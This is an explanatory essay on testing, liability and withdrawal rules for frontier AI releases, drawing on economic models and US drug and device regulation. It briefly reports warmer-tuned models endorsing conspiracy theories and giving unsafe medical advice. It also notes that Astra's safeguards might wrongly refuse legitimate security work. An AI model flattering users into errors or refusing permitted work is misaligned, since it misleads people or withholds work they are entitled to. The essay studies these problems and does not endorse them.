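# Testing, Liability and Withdrawal Rules in the Release of Powerful AI Models

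## What it means to release a product before its benefits are known

Companies release powerful AI models before anyone knows how much good or harm the models will do. Makers of medicines, aircraft and household goods have long faced the same problem. Governments and courts have developed three kinds of rules to deal with it: requirements for evidence before a product goes on sale, legal liability for harm, and powers to withdraw a product. How far each should apply to AI is now a political question, and in 2026 there was a call for AI models to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs.

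### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas earlier AI programs mostly did one job. Developers make a frontier model by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model has learned the patterns in the data. They then refine the model for use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

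Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, usually in steps. Internal use, when the developer's own staff work with the model, comes before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage between research and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from other systems. During internal use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Once outsiders have the model, OpenAI must also guard against large-scale misuse. Outsiders know little about the internal stage, although Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies' in-house systems are more capable than the ones they sell.

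Next, independent experts and government institutes test the model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Safeguards may include training the model to refuse such tasks or filtering its inputs and outputs. After this testing, the developer may give the model to selected partners first and later to anyone who pays, which is called staged release. Customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to it. Throughout, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, so it can monitor how people use the model, tighten a filter or close an account.

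Some developers also publish the weights, and a few do so straight away. Anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it on their own machine. This greatly benefits small companies and researchers, who can adapt the model to a minority language, for example, or use it on medical records without sending the records to anybody. But the developer permanently gives up control of the model. Deleting it from a hosting site will stop many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it will still have their copies. Users can also remove the safeguards far more easily than they can from a model behind an API.

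OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in the late summer of 2026 went through most of these steps in public. In early August the company announced that internal tests meant it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it slowed work on the model while it expanded testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI promised to follow the same principle it had applied to an earlier group of models with worrying biological knowledge, when it brought in external experts. By September 1 the company had concluded that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's strongest cybersecurity functions.

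Two days later, a limited set of organizations received the model, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Business and Pro subscribers received it the next day, September 4. One day of use by the first organizations can have taught OpenAI very little about what these subscribers would do with the model. The meaningful restriction was on the cyber functions, which remained limited to the small group of testers after the general launch.

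### What only wide use can reveal

Testing before release can establish that a model solves a certain class of problem or refuses a certain list of requests. Other facts about its benefits and harms emerge only when many people use it for their own purposes.

Testing before release can miss rare faults that the public then encounters often, partly because the public holds far more conversations with a model than testers do. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. If each of them held one conversation a week, and a model failed badly in one conversation out of a million, a trial of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly miss the fault, but the public would encounter it about 700 times a week.

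Users also differ from testers. They ask for things that nobody anticipated, phrase requests oddly, and may come to rely on the answers. In one study in the same review, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong test results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers over the course of more than 300,000 real interactions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict all of a model's behavior.

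A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, conceding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Benefits are at least as hard to foresee as harms. A model may score very well on an exam yet save nobody time at work, because real tasks are messier than exam questions. Its best use may also be one its makers never considered. The social value of a coding assistant, for example, depends on who adopts it, what they build with it, and what they would have done without it, and a laboratory cannot observe any of these.

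Economists have studied this situation without reference to AI. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyze activities whose effects on the rest of society become clearer only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. Their main case is mergers. An authority can estimate beforehand whether two merging companies will raise prices, but it learns more by watching the merged company, and by then the two have combined their staff and factories. Before an activity begins, it may even be unclear whether it will help or hurt on balance.

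For many products, certainty before release is impossible, and a rule requiring it would keep nearly everything off the market. The release threshold is the minimum probability that a product is good at which releasing it is the best choice. It depends on the size of the possible gain and harm, the cost of further testing, and how easily the maker can withdraw the product.

### Two ways to be wrong

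Whoever decides whether to release a product can err by releasing something harmful or by holding back something useful. People lose their health, their money or their lives through both errors, but the first is much easier to see.

If a dangerous new heart drug reaches the market, some patients suffer injuries that doctors can describe and lawyers can try to trace to the manufacturer. If the drug works but spends three unnecessary years in trials, other patients die in the meantime. Their deaths are recorded as heart disease, and neither their families nor their doctors can tell which of them the drug would have saved, so nobody sues and newspapers don't cover the deaths. An official who fears blame therefore has good reason to worry more about approving a dangerous drug than about delaying an effective one.

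Holding back a good product also cuts off the evidence that might show the decision was a mistake. In the economic model of product regulation in *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), learning after launch continues only while the product stays in use. If a bad product is released, evidence from its use may eventually lead someone to act, but a good product that is held back generates no evidence from users.

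Astra offers a small example of the second error. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse. A security engineer whose request is wrongly refused knows about it and can complain. But if the unrestricted model would have found a flaw in the software of a hospital that is not one of the chosen partners, the hospital's engineer does not know that the restriction left it undiscovered. The same restriction may also have kept an attacker from finding the flaw, and nobody can observe that either.

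Some harms, like some benefits, are hard to detect. In their review, Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. If so, millions of people are each harmed slightly, and none of them could point to an injury. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may introduce rules that are useless or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime.

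### Why the firm's interest differs from society's

A company usually makes the decision to release a product, and its gains and losses differ from society's. An externality is a gain or loss that falls on people other than the company and is not reflected in its profit. New products tend to have both positive and negative externalities.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a good product is worth 100 to society, of which the firm collects 20 in profit. A bad product does society net damage of 300, but the firm still collects 20 because customers have paid and others bear the harm. With no regulation and no lawsuits, the firm gains by releasing the product however likely it is to be bad. Henry and colleagues find the same result in their model, where an unregulated firm launches at once and never withdraws.

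A firm that doesn't bear the harm its product causes is too eager to sell it, but the same firm can also be too reluctant to pay for research because it captures little of the benefit. A rule that corrects one problem may therefore worsen the other. Suppose a regulator now requires tests that cost 30. The firm can earn only 20, so it drops the project, and if the product was a good one, society loses 100.

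AI produces both externalities. When somebody uses an image generator to fake intimate pictures of a real person, the harm falls on that person, who may never have been the developer's customer. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software and the flaw gets fixed, everyone who runs that software is safer, and most of them pay the model's developer nothing.

No real firm is as single-minded as the one in the example. Companies lose customers and damage their reputations when their products do harm, and courts can make them pay for it. OpenAI slowed Astra under its own policy for dangerous capabilities, the preparedness framework, without a regulator telling it to. But it still faced commercial pressure. According to Fortune, the company regards sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue, and a developer that delays also risks losing customers to a rival.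 Such self-restraint narrows the gap between private and social interests, but how much depends on a policy that the company can rewrite.

### Approval, liability and withdrawal

In the history that Henry and colleagues sketch, the first legal tool for closing that gap was liability, imposed through the courts. Powers to order unsafe products off the market followed. Authorization before sale came last, with the rise of specialized agencies in the twentieth century.

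Liability makes a firm legally responsible for the harm or risk it creates. Under strict liability, a restaurant pays if its food makes a diner ill, however clean its kitchen was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by leaving chicken out of the refrigerator overnight. Preventive liability applies before any harm occurs, so an inspector who finds the warm chicken can fine the restaurant even if nobody has eaten it. A firm that expects to pay under any of these rules has a reason to look for dangers before it sells anything. With AI, it is often hard to say who should pay, because the developer of a model, the company that built an app on it and the person who typed the request may all have contributed to the harm.

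A withdrawal rule says when a released product must be restricted, suspended or recalled, and who decides. When drivers report failing brakes, for example, the manufacturer or a safety agency recalls the cars for repair. Such a rule lets society try a product and later reverse the decision, provided that someone collects reports of problems and has the power to act on them. The first prominent case in AI is the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers within minutes, but a withdrawal order cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

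Under premarket approval, a company cannot sell a product until an authority has reviewed the evidence about it and approved it. Prescription medicines are a familiar example. According to figures cited by Henry and colleagues, a drug in the United States takes twelve years on average to get from its first laboratory and animal tests to approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug makers also face an efficacy requirement, which few other industries do. They must show that a drug has some benefit as well as that it is safe.

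Countries rarely rely on one of these tools alone, and the mix varies by industry. Tests of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner lasted less than two years before the United States authorized it. Henry and colleagues link the contrast with drugs to liability, which seems to matter more in aviation than strict approval does. The tools can also conflict. If a federal agency has approved a product and a customer then sues its maker under state law, an American court may have to decide whether the approval blocks the lawsuit. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law.

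## When to test, release or give up: a worked model

Henry and colleagues work out the release threshold for an imaginary planner who counts every gain and loss to society. No real regulator does this, but economists use the planner as a benchmark to measure how far the choices of a firm or regulator depart from the best possible ones.

### Three thresholds

The planner starts with a probability, q, that the product is good, and revises it as evidence arrives. Before release, the planner can keep testing the product, release it or permanently give up on it. Testing costs a fixed amount per unit of time. After release, the planner can leave the product on sale or permanently withdraw it. While on sale, a good product brings society a steady gain and a bad one causes a steady loss.

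Evidence arrives over time, drifting upward for a good product and downward for a bad one. Random noise partly hides the drift, so even a good product can have a run of poor results. Evidence keeps arriving after release, though perhaps at a different speed.

The best policy has three thresholds. The planner gives up if q falls to s*, releases the product if q rises to S*, and keeps testing in between. Once the product is on sale, the planner withdraws it if q falls to z*. Henry and colleagues prove that s* ≤ z* ≤ S*.

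Because of this order, the same evidence can justify different decisions about a product still being tested and one already on sale. Suppose the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. At q = 0.3, the planner withdraws a product that is on sale but continues to test one that isn't. At q = 0.6, the planner keeps an existing product on sale but does not yet release a new one. A regulator may therefore be consistent in allowing an old drug to stay on sale with evidence too weak to get a new one approved.

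The thresholds fall in this order because learning before release has different downsides from learning after it. A test costs the same whether the product is good or bad. Evidence from sales costs no money, but while it comes in, people benefit if the product is good and are harmed if it is bad. Testing is therefore the better way to learn when q is low, because harm is likely. When q is high, harm is unlikely and further testing mostly delays the benefits. If tests are too expensive to be worth running, the three thresholds coincide.

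For the withdrawal threshold there is an exact formula. Expressed as odds, it is:

z*/(1 − z*) = (loss ÷ gain) × (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = √(1 + 4r/m)

Here the loss from a bad product and the gain from a good one are measured per unit of time, r is the planner's discount rate, and m is the speed at which evidence accumulates after release. If the planner learned almost nothing from sales, the last fraction would be close to 1. With a loss three times the gain, the planner would then withdraw at about q = 0.75, where the expected loss and gain are equal. Faster learning shrinks the fraction. If k is 2, the fraction is one third and z* falls to 0.5. The planner accepts some expected harm in the short run because withdrawal is final and better evidence is coming.

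### A two-period example

The following example is much simpler than Henry and colleagues' model and does not come from their paper. Its numbers are invented.

A product can be on sale for two periods. Each period on sale, society gains 10 if the product is good and loses 30 if it is bad. After one period on sale, the planner learns which it is and withdraws a bad product. Before sales begin, the planner can run a single test, which costs 1 and takes no time. Good products pass it 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. A gain or loss counts the same in either period.

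If the planner releases the product at once, a good one brings 20 over the two periods and a bad one costs 30 before its withdrawal. The expected value is:

20q − 30(1 − q) = 50q − 30

This is positive when q is above 0.6. With only one period of sale, q would have to be above 0.75. The second period makes the planner willing to release at a lower q, because only a good product stays on sale. At q = 0.65, for example, the first period brings an expected loss of 4, but the 65% chance of gaining another 10 in the second is worth 6.5.

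If the planner tests first, and releases the product only if it passes, the expected value is:

(0.9 × 20)q − (0.2 × 30)(1 − q) − 1 = 24q − 7

Releasing at once is worth 50q − 30, testing is worth 24q − 7, and giving up is worth 0. Testing is therefore better than giving up when q is above 7/24 (about 0.29), and releasing at once is better than testing when q is above 23/26 (about 0.88). The planner should give up below the first threshold, test between the two, and release at once above the second.

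In the middle range, the test result changes the decision. If q = 0.5, a pass raises the probability that the product is good to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.11. The break-even point for release is 0.6, so the planner releases after a pass and gives up after a failure.

At q = 0.9 the test is no longer worth running. It would save 2.4 on average by catching most of the bad products, but it would also lose 1.8 by rejecting a tenth of the good ones. Adding the test's fee of 1 brings the total loss to 2.8, which is more than the test saves.

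The time a test takes can matter more than its fee. Suppose the test uses up the first of the two periods, so a good product can bring in only 10 instead of 20. Testing first is now worth 15q − 7. With the fee unchanged, the planner tests only when q is between about 0.47 and 0.66, which excludes most of the products that were worth testing before.

### When nobody can undo the release

Now suppose the planner cannot withdraw the product, as with open weights that people have already downloaded. A bad product does harm in both periods, for a total loss to society of 60 instead of 30. The value of releasing at once falls to 80q − 60, and the value of testing instantly and releasing after a pass falls to 30q − 13. The planner now gives up below q = 0.43 and releases without a test only above q = 0.94.

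| q | At once, if withdrawable | Test first, if withdrawable | Best choice | At once, if permanent | Test first, if permanent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −20 | −2.2 | Give up | −44 | −7 | Give up |
| 0.35 | −12.5 | 1.4 | Test | −32 | −2.5 | Give up |
| 0.50 | −5 | 5 | Test | −20 | 2 | Test |
| 0.90 | 15 | 14.6 | Release | 12 | 14 | Test |
| 0.95 | 17.5 | 15.8 | Release | 16 | 15.5 | Release |

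If a release cannot be withdrawn, the decision changes for both doubtful and promising products. At q = 0.35, a product is no longer worth testing, because a bad one that passes the test does twice as much harm. At q = 0.9, a product that could have been released without a test now needs one. So the ability to withdraw a product can justify releasing it with less evidence, but only if somebody will use that ability.

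### What a firm does without rules

Suppose a firm makes the decisions instead of the planner and earns 6 in each period of sale whether the product is good or bad. Society's total already includes that profit, so everyone else gains 4 a period from a good product and loses 36 from a bad one.

The firm earns 12 if it releases the product at once. If it tests first and drops the product after a failure, it earns less than 12 even if the product is certain to be good, because the test costs 1 and one good product in ten fails. If it tests and ignores the result, it earns 11. Withdrawing a product already on sale would mean giving up 6. Without rules, the firm therefore never tests or withdraws, whatever the value of q.

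A bad product now stays on sale for both periods even though it would be easy to withdraw. The firm's policy is worth 80q − 60 to society, the same as if the release were permanent. At q = 0.5, the planner would test, for an expected gain of 5, while the firm's launch brings an expected loss of 20.

The result depends on the assumption that customers keep paying for a harmful product. Henry and colleagues assume this too, and defend it for cases where the evidence of harm is too technical for customers to follow. They also find that the best mix of liability, withdrawal orders and approval rules depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm.

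### Releasing to some people first

In the example, everyone gets the product or nobody does. A planner who can also control how fast a technology spreads has to decide how many people should use it while its harms are still uncertain. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to very different answers, mainly because society finds out about harm differently in each.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that any sector of the economy can adopt and that improves faster than the one it replaces. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, since an AI model that writes better text also writes better disinformation. Each year without a disaster makes a later one seem less likely,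 so the planner lets more sectors adopt the technology, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

In the numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60.

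A better technology spreads more slowly because faster improvement also means more damage in a disaster, and because a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The effect reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The timetable is also long partly because the two technologies start at equal quality in the calculation, so at first there is almost nothing to gain from switching.

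The crucial assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology spreads widely. But they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, again with two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period depends on how widely people adopt it, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. When society can reverse adoption, the planner should adopt fully at once unless harm is quite likely, because society learns nothing by waiting. This holds even in some cases where the first period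 will probably do more harm than good, such as the product with q = 0.65.

When adoption is irreversible, selling to some customers first can be better than selling to everyone at once. Suppose the two-period product has q = 0.75 and is not tested, and that selling to half of the customers gives a 50% chance of detecting a bad product. If harm appears, the planner stops expanding sales and withdraws the product if possible. If no harm appears, everyone can buy it in the second period. When the product can be withdrawn, selling to everyone at once is worth 7.5 and starting with half is worth 3.75. When it can't, the values are 0 and about 1.9. Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a pessimistic planner, who would otherwise reject the technology, may allow a little use to learn from it.

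A good test weakens this case for learning through use. At q = 0.75, the instant test in the example is worth 11 for a withdrawable product and 9.5 for a permanent one, far more than selling either product without the test. Gans replies that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people respond. For instance, a study might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess, but not whether students lose motivation or find new ways to learn over the following years.

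The value of a small first release also depends on how much the earliest users reveal. Gans assumes that doubling the number of users doubles the chance of discovering harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that each additional user reveals less than the one before. When harm is very uncertain and release is reversible, their planner therefore starts with a beta test, meaning a trial with a limited number of users. An unregulated developer may also run one, but with more users than the planner would choose, because most of the harm falls on others. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example. A few hundred users will soon run into a common fault but will probably miss a very rare one, so which assumption fits better depends on how common the fault is.

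Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through both use and the passage of time, since some side effects may appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. They propose a cap on how far the technology can spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned privately or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. A firm that doesn't bear the full harm will go slower than the cap only if it sees a good reason for caution, and then its caution benefits society too. However, to set the cap, the regulator must know society's possible gains and losses well enough to work out the path a social planner would choose. The analysis also assumes that expansion is irreversible,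 which fits open-weight models better than models their developers can switch off.

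## How medicines and medical devices must be tested before sale

In the United States, a new drug usually goes through years of trials in people before the FDA approves it. Medical devices face looser rules, and most new ones reach patients without a clinical trial.

### From proof of safety to proof of benefit

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in a sweet but poisonous liquid and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked the flavor but not the toxicity. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA had to seize the stock on the ground that an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one didn't. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

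Under the 1938 law, the FDA had at most 180 days to object to a drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling it. The company did not have to show that the drug worked. According to *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), critics at hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959 accused companies of patenting minor variations on existing drugs and promoting them to doctors with exaggerated claims. The critics said doctors had little reason to be skeptical, because their patients paid for the drugs.

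Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, with little oversight. In 1962 Congress put trials in people under FDA control. It also added the efficacy requirement and abolished the 180-day limit, so no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it.

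Thalidomide was unsafe, and requiring proof that it helped people sleep would have protected nobody. But the scandal gave Senator Kefauver the votes to require proof that drugs worked, a rule meant to stop patients from wasting money on drugs that didn't.

### The path of a new drug

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results and a plan for the first trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. In June 2026 the agency proposed a pilot program in which outside institutions would help companies write and review these plans, according to *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

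Testing in people usually has three phases. The table gives the FDA's typical figures for the size and length of each phase. The success rates are for 2011 to 2020 and come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group.

| Stage | Main question | People | Length | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20–100 | Several months | 52% |
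| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to help patients? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it beat a placebo or an existing treatment? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 58% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | 6–10 months (target) | 91% |

Multiplying these rates shows that about one in thirteen drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. The FDA rejects few of the others. Companies abandon most of them earlier, especially after phase 2, which gives the first serious indication of whether a drug helps patients.

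In a typical phase 3 trial, a computer assigns each patient at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, which may be an inactive placebo. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which, so their hopes can't influence the results. Since the two groups are otherwise alike, a large difference between them at the end probably comes from the drug.

The company then submits a new drug application with its full results. The FDA reanalyzes the data, inspects factories and sometimes consults a committee of outside experts. It aims to decide within ten months for most drugs and six for those that promise a major improvement. It can approve the drug or tell the company what is missing. An approval covers particular uses, and the company may advertise the drug only for those, although doctors can legally prescribe it for others.

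### Why trials miss rare harms

Even a large phase 3 trial is too small to detect some dangerous side effects. According to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if nobody in a group of n people suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

If a side effect affects each patient with probability p, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if none of the n patients in a trial has the side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n.

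Suppose a company tests a drug on 3,000 people and none has liver failure. The company can be 95% confident only that the drug causes liver failure in fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a group of this size will have no cases 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the company would need to give the drug to 30,000 people. If a million patients take the drug after approval, about 100 will have liver failure at that rate.

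Real trials are even more likely to miss a side effect. If half of the 3,000 participants take a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug, and the chance of missing the side effect rises to 86%. A single case may also not raise suspicion, particularly if the harm is common anyway, like the heart attacks that led to the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx. And no trial can reveal a harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. The Hospitalist reports that most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals (the main trials of whether a drug works) enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

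Many problems emerge only after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. It counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety announcements. At least one of these affected 71 of the drugs (32%), and the first typically came about four years after approval.

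Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so they do not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of new drugs. In most cases the drug stayed on sale and doctors learned more about who should avoid it. But patients who took it in the first few years did so without that knowledge.

### Approving drugs on less evidence

For some serious diseases, waiting for full proof that a drug helps patients would take too long. A trial of a drug for a slow-growing cancer, for example, might take many years to show that patients live longer. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a company can instead show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure, such as tumor shrinkage, that predicts the real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients do benefit, as BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a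 Potentially Risky Evolution* explains.

Accelerated approval resembles the planner's decision to release a product early and keep learning about it. It works only if the company finishes the confirmatory trial and the FDA acts on a bad result. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, was withdrawn about four years after its confirmatory trial failed.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* tracks 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Of the 52, 33 later gained traditional approval for their first use, 11 were off the market and 8 still had only accelerated approval. Safety actions, mostly new warnings, affected 36 of the drugs and were common even among those that gained traditional approval (26 of 33). Only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

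Companies can also use surrogate endpoints outside this program. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study of cancer drug approvals over two decades. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate endpoint. A regular approval does not carry the same duty to run a confirmatory trial, so doctors may never find out whether the drug prolongs life in its new use.

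In February 2026, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced a broader change. The agency would by default expect one convincing trial of a new drug, supported by confirmatory evidence, instead of the two it had normally expected since the 1960s. According to BioSpace's *It's Official*, the confirmatory evidence might be an explanation of how the drug works, results in a related disease or animal studies. The FDA did not need a new law because Congress had made the second trial optional in 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out.

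The second trial used to screen out useless drugs that had passed the first by luck, but it also rejected some effective ones. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) describes the usual conventions for one trial, which give a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck and an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing. If 1,000 drugs reach this stage and 200 of them work, 160 effective drugs and 20 useless ones would pass a single trial. If every drug had to pass two such trials, 128 effective drugs would get through, along with probably no more than one useless drug. In this example, dropping the second trial lets through 32 more effective drugs and about 20 more useless ones. Makary and Prasad argue that a single well-designed trial can be better than the older kind. Confirmatory evidence should also catch some of the useless drugs, but how many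 depends on how strictly the FDA judges it.

The change was smaller in practice than it sounds, because one had been the most common number of studies behind an approval since 2017, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. The new single-trial default mainly affects companies working outside cancer and rare diseases, because they had still expected to run two trials. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that Makary and Prasad gave no evidence for their prediction that drug development would surge. Former FDA officials also criticized how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The FDA was still using the single-trial standard in December.

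A therapy designed around a single patient's genetic mutation cannot be tested in even one conventional trial. The FDA issued draft guidance for such therapies five days after the one-trial announcement, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). Under the draft, a company can rely more heavily on evidence that its therapy acts on the known biological cause of the disease.

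### Devices and the comparison with older products

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in the lowest class and usually need no formal testing, powered wheelchairs are in the middle class, and implantable pacemakers are in the highest. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) describes the two main routes to market.

High-risk devices need full premarket approval. To get it, the maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which requires a clinical trial. These trials are often weaker than drug trials. Dubin and colleagues cite a study of heart devices in which only 27% of the supporting trials assigned patients at random.

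Medium-risk devices usually go through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often with laboratory tests alone. This spares companies from repeating trials for every small improvement. However, the older device may have reached the market through comparison with a still older one. After several such comparisons, a new device can differ greatly from any that doctors have studied in a trial. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine recommended phasing out 510(k), but the FDA still uses it.

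A product's route to market also affects later lawsuits. The Supreme Court barred many state claims over fully approved devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* but allowed a claim over an approved drug in *Wyeth v. Levine*.

Dubin and colleagues studied devices that entered the market from 2008 to 2017, either through 510(k) or with full approval, and tracked recalls until the end of 2019. The 510(k) devices made up 97% of those recalled, but this does not show that they were more likely to be recalled, because they also made up 99% of all the devices studied (28,246, compared with 310 that had full approval).

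Fully approved devices, however, were more likely to be recalled than 510(k) devices. About 11% of the 510(k) devices had a recall, compared with 27% of the fully approved ones. After adjusting for time on the market, a fully approved device had 2.7 times the risk of a recall and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind.

This comparison could also wrongly suggest that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. The FDA requires full approval for the devices that can do most harm, and it watches them more closely after sale, which reveals more faults. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier studies, reports that the FDA let some high-risk devices through 510(k), where they made up about 2% of clearances from 2003 to 2007 but 16% of the most serious recalls of 510(k) devices from 2005 to 2009. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap suggests that high-risk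 devices are more prone to serious recalls whichever route they take.

Recall rates also depend on how devices are counted. A company can modify a fully approved device through a supplement to its original application. Dubin and colleagues count the original and all its supplements as one device, so a fault in any later version adds to the recall rate. An earlier study, which probably counted supplements separately, found nearly 6,000 fully approved devices and a serious recall rate of 0.45%, compared with about 5% in Dubin and colleagues' study.

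Neither figure measures how much the stricter route helps. To measure this, researchers would need to know how often the same pacemakers would have failed if their makers had skipped the trials.

### Evidence on delay and haste

Researchers have tried to measure both errors that a regulator can make. Peltzman studied drugs that patients never received because of the 1962 law. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

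To find out whether the law was responsible, Peltzman used data from before 1963 to build a statistical model of new drug introductions. The model used prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted that 41 new drugs would have been introduced each year after 1962 if the law had not changed. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the law was responsible. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

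There are good reasons to doubt the size of this estimate. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model accounts for that fall but uses only 15 years of data. Companies might also have run short of easy discoveries or become more careful after thalidomide, even without the new rules.

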